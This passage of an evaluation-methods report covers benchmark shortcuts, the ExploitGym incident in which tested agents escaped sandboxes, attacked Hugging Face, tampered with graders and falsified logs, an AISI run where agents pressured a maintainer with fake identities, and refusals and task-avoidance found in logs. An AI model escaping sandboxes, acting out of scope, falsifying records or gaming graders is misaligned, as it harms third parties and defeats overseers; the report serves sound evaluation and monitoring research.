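The high rates on SWE-bench Pro came mostly from fixes left in the commit history, which Jain had sealed off in Cursor's tests. Claude Fable 5 had violations on 73.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 68.3%. The rates for their successors were 11.1% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because access to the history and the internet varied between the runs. Part of the drop also occurs because a model that stops copying fixes fails some tasks, and failed tasks are not counted, but this explains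 only about 7 points of the drop for Fable. On the 36 tasks that both versions passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four.

These rates should not be applied to SWE-bench Pro as a whole. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 tasks in their sample, which would be very unlikely if the sample resembled the full benchmark.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on ten of 78 tasks, and no other model had more than three. The paper reports a rise in violations from one generation to the next here too, but for Anthropic's models the differences are one or two tasks out of 67, too small to establish a trend. None of GPT-6 Astra's 72 passes was unearned. It also has the top score on the 2.1 leaderboard, 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

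All Terminal-Bench runs in this study used Claude Code or Codex, the model companies' own scaffolds. In those runs, at most about one in eight passing tasks involved a violation. With Pilot's scaffold, the agent read the test files in 97% of runs. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a submitter's scaffold can compromise far more of a leaderboard score than the model's own shortcuts do.

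#### How far to trust the judges

To validate the method, two of the paper's authors separately labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or a violation. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with so few cases the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. These were also the clearer cases, since both people had chosen the same label. The other eight runs had no agreed label to compare the verdict with. One of the two was consistently harsher, so the measured rate of unearned passes would depend partly on whose standard the judges followed.

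#### Testing a repair with fresh runs

Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks. After each repair, they replayed the recorded shortcut to confirm that it no longer worked, then ran new agents on the task and judged any passes by the same method.

On a SWE-bench Pro task, the agent copied the fix from the commit history. The task's settings also named the commit that contained the fix, but the harness never used that field, so editing it would have had no effect. Fixing the task required removing the commit from the agent's container. New agents then solved the task legitimately.

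Three models had each passed a task from Agents' Last Exam by downloading a ready-made description of a robot instead of working it out from the parts. They found it on different sites, so the researchers blocked internet access entirely rather than site by site. Each model then made three new attempts, and the only pass was one by Fable 5. The task was still possible without the download, but far harder than it had appeared from the original passes.

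Another SWE-bench Pro task showed why replaying the old shortcut isn't enough to test a repair. The first repair blocked the recorded command, so the replay failed as intended. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers deleted that copy, none of the next attempts reached the hidden material, and one passed legitimately. The researchers claim only that these agents did not find another route to the hidden material in the attempts they had.

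## ExploitGym: failed isolation and altered logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, sent each other messages through a service meant only for installing software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. This was a far larger failure than the one Luo and colleagues found, a leaked file in a container that they could delete before running the task again.

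ExploitGym has 898 tasks. As in Cybench, the agent has to capture a flag, but it must do so by exploiting one specified vulnerability in a real program. The agent is told that any other route counts as a failure. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and installed software from an internal service that supplied copies of packages.

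Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the logs at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited unknown flaws in the package service, used login details that other people had exposed online, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

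### Why the agents went so far

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability, so those tasks have no solution of the intended kind. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability is exploitable. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

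The 22% and the 30–40% are not quite consistent. If 30% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, that is about 270 tasks, and models had produced a correct flag for at least 70 of them. Either the 30–40% estimate is too high or some of the earlier passes came from models that didn't solve the task as intended.

Hard tasks also keep agents running for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board, so the 93% figure doesn't show how much impossibility itself mattered. The logs give more direct evidence of its role. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its assigned bug could never reveal the flag, and it used its first message to ask other agents for ideas.

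OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets that lasted for days. Once the agents could communicate, they could pool their work. A newer agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, so that the rest could learn from the results. AISI's tests on Terminal-Bench had shown that larger budgets reveal more ability, but here larger budgets also gave agents more time to look for a way out of the environment.

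Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. They expected a judge to read their logs and fail any agent that had seen the flag too early. They therefore spent much of their later work trying to make a cheat look legitimate, by swapping the target program for an easier one, tampering with the grader or falsifying logs.

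The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' logs. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places more emphasis on the search for solutions and notes that the agents' scores did not improve.

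The grading was faulty even apart from the attack. Under the instructions, agents would fail for breaking a rule that the grader didn't enforce, which is the mismatch NIST warns against. An agent that just submitted the calculated flag would have passed any task, including an impossible one.

The research model had learned some of the agents' behaviour in training, so these conditions don't fully explain it. OpenAI found that probing of its infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the model. The agents had sometimes earned rewards for such behaviour.

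### Isolation between agents

OpenAI had separated the sandboxes from each other but connected them all to the same package service. Agents noticed traces of other agents' activity there and realised that they could leave messages. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that this was a familiar kind of bad design. Horatau points out that designers of modern sandboxes assume an attacker will eventually break in, and add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. In its own account, published a few days earlier, OpenAI stresses that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws to get out. Both can be right, because the flaws were new but a single shared service still should not have been able to expose every agent.

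OpenAI also "missed and failed to act on" warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been leaving each other messages through the service during training since May, and an internal team had noticed some of this by the end of that month. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity then crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

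Isolation matters for measurement as well as security. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume independent attempts. If agents share notes, one discovery can turn many failures into passes at once, and the score measures the group's ability, not each agent's. Margins of error that treat the runs as independent will then be too narrow.

### Falsified and missing records

Because the agents expected a judge to read their logs, at least 20% of those in the investigators' set of about 1,300 logs expressed a clear interest in tampering with what the judge would see. Over several days, agents developed ways to falsify the record of a tool call, so that the log showed a different command from the one the environment ran, or output the command never produced. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 logs, or about 7%.

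The falsified records the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably higher, since the search missed at least one known case and a careful forgery would be harder to detect than a test. The investigators doubt that agents falsified records on a large scale, because agents had to take visible steps to set up a false record, and if some had hidden everything, others should have only partly succeeded.

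Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier log entries, apparently without success. They could edit log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI kept the real logs elsewhere. As far as the investigators could tell, this protection held until at least July 13. The investigation did not cover the next six days, during which agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

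Storing logs where the agent can't reach them protects existing entries but doesn't ensure that new ones are accurate. If the agent can alter the software that reports a command's output, even a secure archive can contain false reports. The recording must therefore also happen outside the agent's reach. Recording just outside the container is not enough, because some agents broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine. OpenAI is now adding sensors to the host computers that run the virtual machines.

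This distinction may explain an apparent contradiction between the two reports. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say agents altered outputs in the logs that the investigators were reading. OpenAI may mean that nobody changed an entry after the system stored it, or its graders and monitors may use different logs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

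Evaluators also need a second, independent record to check the first against. For example, network traffic or the target server's logs could show whether a command really ran. In this case, the agents' written reasoning partly served this purpose. The agents made no apparent effort to disguise it and celebrated when a falsified record worked, but evaluators can't rely on every model to be so open.

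Most of the logs had gaps too. When a container reset, the agent's recent activity disappeared from both the log and the agent's memory. One agent found messages it did not remember sending. Other logs broke off early for unknown reasons.

#### Tracing 100 messages

To estimate how much was missing from the logs, the investigators compared them with a copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random from July 7 to July 13, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every log for the action that wrote each message. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and could not trace one. For the other six, it identified the agent that probably wrote the message but not the action, in most cases because the log had ended or a reset had removed that part of it.

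Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the logs contain a little over 90% of it. In a sample of 100 messages, 93 could be traced to an exact action, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate that resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity is consistent with their figure.

The same check had exposed a much larger gap earlier in the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 logs, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tried to trace 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to the agents that wrote them, and succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 logs, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Without the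 board to compare against, the investigators could easily have assumed that the first set covered most of the activity.

The board was an imperfect second record because the agents could write to it. By the time OpenAI copied it on July 20, agents had gained administrator access to the service and may have been able to delete messages. The investigators saw attempts to delete messages, but none that succeeded. Their method also can't detect agents that never posted, or the smaller amount of communication elsewhere.

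### Limits of the investigation

The investigators had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, and agreed to answer seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators could say whether a cut mattered, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report marks. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

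Most of that went on having GPT-5.6 Sol read the logs, many of which ran to millions of tokens. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. It also tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Its first search for deception found none of the falsified tool records.

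GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They think a person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but nobody could have read so much in six days. The passages they quote from the logs are stronger evidence than their reports that something did not happen, such as large-scale forgery or attempts to deceive people at OpenAI.

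Investigators who depend on a company's invitation may go easy on it, and Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They say that not wanting to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents affected their judgement during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, is more critical of OpenAI's technical report, which he thinks treats the problem as mostly ordinary. He objects that, unlike the investigators' report, it quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning verbatim. OpenAI's accompanying post does quote some.

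### AISI's test on the open internet

Better isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do. An incident at AISI later that month supports this, because the agents there were allowed to use the internet and none escaped a sandbox.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent used fake identities to press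 the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Apparently impossible tasks were again a factor. Errors in the prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the test's scope, but in other runs it had the instructions it needed and still went out of scope. Agents also made contact with each other. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts. Separate sandboxes don't prevent this contact if the agents can all write to the same public website.

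AISI had not told its agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. Such a rule might have helped, as rules did on Cybench. But OpenAI had given its agents clear limits, and they attacked Hugging Face even though they often noted that it was outside those limits.

### What changed, and what it costs

Neither organisation monitored the agents' behaviour closely enough during these tests. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.

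OpenAI already used models to monitor agents' reasoning in other work, but not in these evaluations. In August, it began requiring this monitoring for all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is a weak test of how the monitor would handle a new kind of incident, because OpenAI had used lessons from this one to improve its monitoring.

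Both organisations are also trying to reduce the harm from impossible tasks. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely, using graders that reward them for doing so. A benchmark could similarly score a correct report of an impossible task separately from a failure.

OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and is placing risky agents in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. These agents get no direct or indirect internet access, though some may use a service that supplies cached web pages. AISI still allows internet access but is building finer controls into its simulated networks and now requires evaluators to justify opening the connection.

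Closing the network makes a hacking test less realistic. AISI had left it open because a human attacker would have internet access and because agents needed to download tools. Without those tools, a capable agent may fail, so its score is only a lower bound on its ability. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software, which suggests that evaluators could provide much of what agents need in advance. OpenAI had tried to meet that need with its package service, but the service became the route out of the sandbox. Giving each sandbox a separate, read-only copy of the packages would remove that route, but agents would lack any tool the evaluator had not thought to include.

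## τ-bench Airline: finding faulty tasks by reading logs

The agents on ExploitGym reacted so drastically to impossible tasks that the tasks came under scrutiny. Usually an impossible task is only recorded as another failure in an agent's score. About half of the 50 tasks in τ-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, were faulty, and researchers used logs to distinguish these faults from the agents' mistakes.

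Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. In each airline task, a language model plays a customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent talks to this customer, looks up flights and bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy on changes, refunds and compensation. In one task, a passenger wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent must refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead. After the conversation, the grader compares the database with its expected state. In a few tasks, it also checks for certain text in the agent's replies.

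An unnecessary lookup therefore doesn't lower the agent's score, while a wrong booking usually makes it fail the task. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this difference from logs in *SABER*. For Claude Sonnet 4, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of passing by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. They conclude that agents need extra checks before they change anything. This is sensible, but part of the gap comes from the grading, because an extra change almost always leaves the database in the wrong state.

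### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that only returns empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the 19 tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent can pass by doing nothing, without ever reading the policy. Only 6% of the tasks in τ-bench's retail section have this weakness. An agent can pass one further airline task by printing the entire database, because the grader only checks whether the reply contains a piece of the database's text.

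On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, 13 of the 26 entries score below 38%, which is what an agent that does nothing scores. The scaffold accounts for some of these low scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56% with a scaffold made for the benchmark, but 18% with the general-purpose one that Kapoor and Stroebl used.

Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting results next to suitable baselines, and the do-nothing score is an obvious one here. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be wrong, though, because an agent that checks the booking, applies the policy and refuses deserves to pass. That agent and an idle one leave the database in the same final state, but a reader can tell them apart from the log.

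### What a log has to contain

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs, and recommend that it also include what the grader received and decided. If a part is missing, some questions have no answer:

| Part of the log | Contents | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Instructions, policy, system prompt, tools, settings and the environment's starting state | Did the agent break a rule, or did nobody tell it the rule? |
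| Execution | Reasoning, messages, tool calls, results and errors | Did the agent make a mistake, or did a tool fail? |
| Outputs | The final submission and the reason the run stopped | Did the agent give up, or did it reach a limit? |
| Grading | The grader's input, rules and decision | Was the answer wrong, or did the grader misread it? |

Collecting the inputs can be hard because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions. Tool results also matter more than evaluators might expect. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the models that they were being tested, and researchers noticed this only later. Logs must also be accurate as well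 as complete. During the ExploitGym attack, some tool records were inaccurate because agents had falsified them.

### AISI's review of 6,390 logs

The UK AI Security Institute used several methods to find the refusals that had distorted its hacking results. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything odd. They then measured the length and make-up of all 6,390 logs, and finally searched some of them for specific behaviour.

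Simple counts were very informative. Most attempts with fewer than 100 messages succeeded, so a large group with about 800 messages stood out, and these turned out to be the refusals. The model responsible had typed many of its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. That count, about 85 uses per attempt, would have looked suspicious even without reading the messages.

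Other models gave up without refusing. On a sample of unsolved tasks, three of these models spent 20% to 60% of their messages declaring the task unsolvable, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. One ended with "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!" These messages tended to grow longer as the models stopped using tools. The institute's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, adds that two models used a tool in fewer than half of their messages, although instructed to use one in every message.

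The institute had GPT-4.1 label such messages one at a time, which was more reliable than giving it whole logs. Checking 90 logs for ten kinds of statement cost about £300. The full set would have cost about £21,000 at that rate, but the actual figure would probably have been lower because the 90 were failed attempts that had used up their token limits. Staff only spot-checked the labels.

The review couldn't give corrected pass rates, because a model that gave up might have failed anyway. The institute would have had to fix the problem and rerun the tasks to find out.

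### Building a scanner in seven steps

Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, CAISI and METR, set out a general procedure for this kind of work, using a scanner for refusals on Cybench as their running example. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles that cover much the same ground, but these are conditions an analysis should meet, not a sequence of steps.

| Step in Dubois and colleagues | Refusal example | Related principle in Kirgis and colleagues |
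|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Check whether surprisingly low scores are valid | Decide what the analysis is meant to test |
| 2. Organise the logs | Remove incomplete runs and standardise the records | Confirm that the logs include everything essential |
| 3. Explore the logs | Notice agents that call steps "too dangerous" or stop halfway | Get labels that people have validated |
| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether refusals caused the failures | Decide what the analysis is meant to test |
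| 5. Develop a scanner | Have a judge put each log in one of four categories | Get labels that people have validated |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compare its labels with a researcher's | Get labels that people have validated |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals by model and rerun the affected tasks | Measure how the labels relate to passing and failing |

The first scanner searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals differently and some avoid a task without using any of the usual words. A longer keyword list would find more refusals, but it would also flag more agents that apologise for a typing error and carry on. Keywords work better when a model repeats a stock phrase, as one did in AISI's earlier review.

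The researchers replaced the keyword search with a judge that distinguished four cases: the agent made an honest attempt, refused at first but made progress, avoided the task without refusing, or refused throughout. The judge had to read the whole log because an agent that refuses early may comply later. In trials, the judge sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the attempt. The researchers advise telling the judge explicitly that its job is to grade, and marking clearly where the log begins and ends.

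The judge's labels matched the researcher's in 99% of cases. The researchers noticed in the results that some agents had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition of avoiding a task and tested the revised scanner on the same labelled logs, so it still needed a test on new ones. On faulty benchmarks, the new definition would also wrongly count an agent as avoiding a task when it correctly reports that the task is impossible.

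The 99% figure is best read as part of an illustration, because the example's details are inconsistent. The paper describes the labelled set as both 400 logs and a quarter of the data, but the example database holds 1,247 logs, and the text names two different models as the judge. The paper also lists as open questions how many logs a validation needs, how much accuracy drops on long logs, and how much a scanner's verdicts vary when it reads the same log twice.

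According to the principles, someone looking for a rare, dangerous action, such as an agent deleting a database, should worry most about missing a case, because people can check the few hits by hand. Someone estimating how a behaviour affects scores also has to limit false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues also suggest counting how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs before trying a more elaborate analysis. If nearly all attempts to cheat are in failed runs, cheating can't have raised the score much.

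### Measuring consistency with pass^k

An airline needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, so τ-bench results often use pass^k, the chance of k passes in a row. Evaluators have to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c passes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n:

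pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent passes a task in six of eight attempts and k is 3. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight attempts, and 20 of them contain only passes, so the estimate is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the observed pass rate of 75% would give 42%. That method overestimates on average, because random variation in the pass rate raises its cube more than it lowers it. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. When k equals the number of attempts, a task adds to the score only if the agent passed every attempt.

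### Faults in half of the tasks

Kirgis and colleagues studied the airline results of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all run in the same simple scaffold. They started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did worse than weaker ones. The second pattern suggests a faulty task, because greater ability should not hurt an agent's performance on a sound one.

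They then had two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read failed runs together with the policy and the expected answer, and decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Sonnet 33. The researchers checked every task themselves and found 25 faulty, of which GPT-5 had missed two and Sonnet one. A quarter to a third of the judges' flags were false alarms. The researchers checked the tasks after the judges had flagged them, so the flags may have influenced their decisions. For this reason, Dubois and colleagues advise keeping human labellers unaware of a scanner's output.

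| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer conflicts with the policy | 9 | The agent is supposed to cancel a basic economy booking that doesn't meet any condition for cancelling |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer doesn't specify which booking to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had already audited the benchmark and published a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. They describe a task in which the policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants neither, yet the expected answer includes a $150 certificate, so an agent can pass only by breaking the policy to issue it.

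The Amazon team flagged 24 airline tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues later identified. Some of the disagreement looks like inconsistency. Kirgis and colleagues describe two consecutive tasks as having the same fault, a certificate issued without the required change or cancellation, but the Amazon team flagged only one of them.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the 13 models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' ability by about half.

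#### Testing the result

If the 20.8% covers all 50 tasks, the average score on the 25 excluded tasks was only about 1.6%. Removing half of a benchmark's tasks can at most double the average, and this removal nearly did. The evidence that the excluded tasks were faulty is in the task-by-task list, which readers can compare with the policy and the logs. The higher score is not evidence of faults, because removing the 25 hardest tasks from a flawless benchmark would also raise the average sharply.

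Agents could still pass some of the faulty tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives single-attempt results for 13 agents on all 50 tasks, in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, and on the 26 tasks without known faults, in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The agents averaged 44% on the full set and 62% on the 26 tasks, which implies about 25% on the 24 excluded tasks. An agent could pass a faulty task by breaking the policy in the same way as the expected answer, or because the simulated customer happened to interpret an ambiguous instruction as the task's author had intended, but few agents would do either five times in a row.

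The remaining tasks also vary widely in difficulty. If agents had a 62% chance of passing each task, they would pass a task five times in a row only 9% of the time. The actual average is near 40%, which means that they pass some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

A more serious limitation is that the search could find only faults that make agents fail. It began with tasks that agents failed, and the judges read only failed runs, so it could not catch an agent passing a task without the tested ability. The do-nothing result shows that agents can pass some τ-bench tasks this way. An idle agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^5 is also 38%, nearly twice the average of the 13 models.

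Neither study reports how many of the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes are among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues kept. Quite a few probably are, because in 13 of the 25 the customer presses for something the policy forbids. If those 13 tasks require only a refusal, an idle agent would score at least 52% on the corrected set, well above the average of 40.0%. Correcting a task's expected answer can also make the task one that an idle agent passes. In the task with the $150 certificate, the right outcome is an unchanged database, so an idle agent passes only the corrected version. The 40.0% is fairer to agents than the 20.8%, but it may overstate their ability.

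Another fault that helped agents was in a τ-bench scaffold. Its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test, so the Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed all results for that scaffold in December 2025.

Sierra has since revised the benchmark. Its *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections from Amazon's audits and from other contributors, such as Anthropic. In the announcement, Sierra mentions wrong expected actions, ambiguities and tighter grading, but not the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

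### Agents that give in to customers

Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to examine how agents failed. For the 13 tasks with insistent customers, a judge counted the runs in which the agent gave in to pressure and granted a credit, refund or upgrade against the policy. It did not count runs in which the agent broke the policy without any pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

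The grader records an improper refund and an incorrect rebooking as the same kind of failure. An airline would see them differently, because customers can learn to provoke improper refunds. Real customers may also argue more often than the simulated ones, since only some of the tasks have the customer pressure the agent. An agent's τ-bench score could therefore be a poor predictor of how much money it would lose the airline.

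The paper predicts that some models would probably "degrade catastrophically" with adversarial users, but 13 simulated tasks are weak evidence for that. A language model playing an insistent customer may be easier or harder to resist than a person, and the paper doesn't report how often people agreed with this judge. Resistance to persuasion is also a poor measure on its own, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score. It should be reported with how often customers get what the policy entitles them to.

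### Objections to log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation requires log analysis. They agree in theory with the objection that evaluators should simply build better benchmarks, but reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. τ-bench gives both positions some support. Anyone who had compared the expected answers with the policy could have caught the nine conflicts before running an agent, and Zhu and colleagues exposed the do-nothing problem with a trivial agent. But some faults appeared only in conversation. In one task the simulated customer confused the direction of a flight, and in another it cancelled a booking instead of asking for a certificate.

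Others object that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, which depends on whether it would still succeed if the set-up changed slightly. The idle agent is an extreme example, since it gets the right outcome in 19 tasks but would be useless to an airline. A stronger objection is that separate tests can measure specific risks. For example, a benchmark full of insistent customers could measure improper refunds from the database alone. But its designers would first have to know that persuasion was a problem worth testing, and reading logs is a good way to find out.

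The most practical objection to reading logs is that judges make mistakes too, so they need evaluating themselves, and that long logs are expensive to read. The money might be better spent on more tasks or more attempts. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely reveals more than extra runs would. This is convincing for τ-bench, where more attempts would only have measured the faulty tasks more precisely, but less convincing for very long or deceptive logs. In the ExploitGym investigation, the model that read the logs found none of the falsified tool records in its first search for deception. The τ-bench judges were useful mainly because people could check all 50 tasks afterwards.

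Software has made reading logs easier. Inspect Scout can run scanners on thousands of logs in parallel and compare their labels with human ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a ready-made scanner that finds commands that failed because a tool was missing, so that evaluators can install the tool and try again. Docent, from the research group Transluce, helps researchers search and summarise large sets of logs, and Kirgis and colleagues used it to run their judges. They report that Transluce raised results on a hacking test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

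Outsiders can use these tools only if evaluators share their logs. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to routinely release logs with their benchmark results, restricting access where necessary. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard already offers encrypted τ-bench logs for download, so other researchers can check the results without leaving readable copies of the tasks on the web.

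## Web-agent benchmarks: checking automated judges against expert labels

On τ-bench, people could check every task that the judges flagged. Web agents, which use a browser to shop, book or look things up, produce too many runs for that, and several of their benchmarks grade runs with an automated judge. The judge's mistakes affect the scores, so anyone using the scores needs to know how often the judge is wrong and whether its mistakes favour some agents over others.

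WebArena tests agents on six websites that the evaluator hosts, including a shop, a forum and a map. It grades some replies by string matching and others with a judge, and both make simple mistakes. In one task, the agent must work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted a reply that gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Zhu and colleagues also found that the judge accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A", and that string matching can pass a reply that contains the right answer among irrelevant text. They estimate that such faults raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

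String matching can also fail a correct reply. If an agent is asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine and answers in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park, it fails because WebArena accepts only the park's name. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts grade agents' runs and found that rule-based checks wrongly failed runs more often than they wrongly passed them. The experts judged that an agent based on GPT-4o completed 42.3% of its WebArena tasks, but only 25.6% passed under the benchmark's own rules.

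### Why success on a website is hard to define in code

Grading a task with code requires listing every acceptable outcome in advance. If a user wants an agent to find a listing for a Google Pixel phone and post an offer, several listings may be suitable, but the grading code may accept only one. Live websites make this harder, because a redesign can break the code or invalidate the task. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions.

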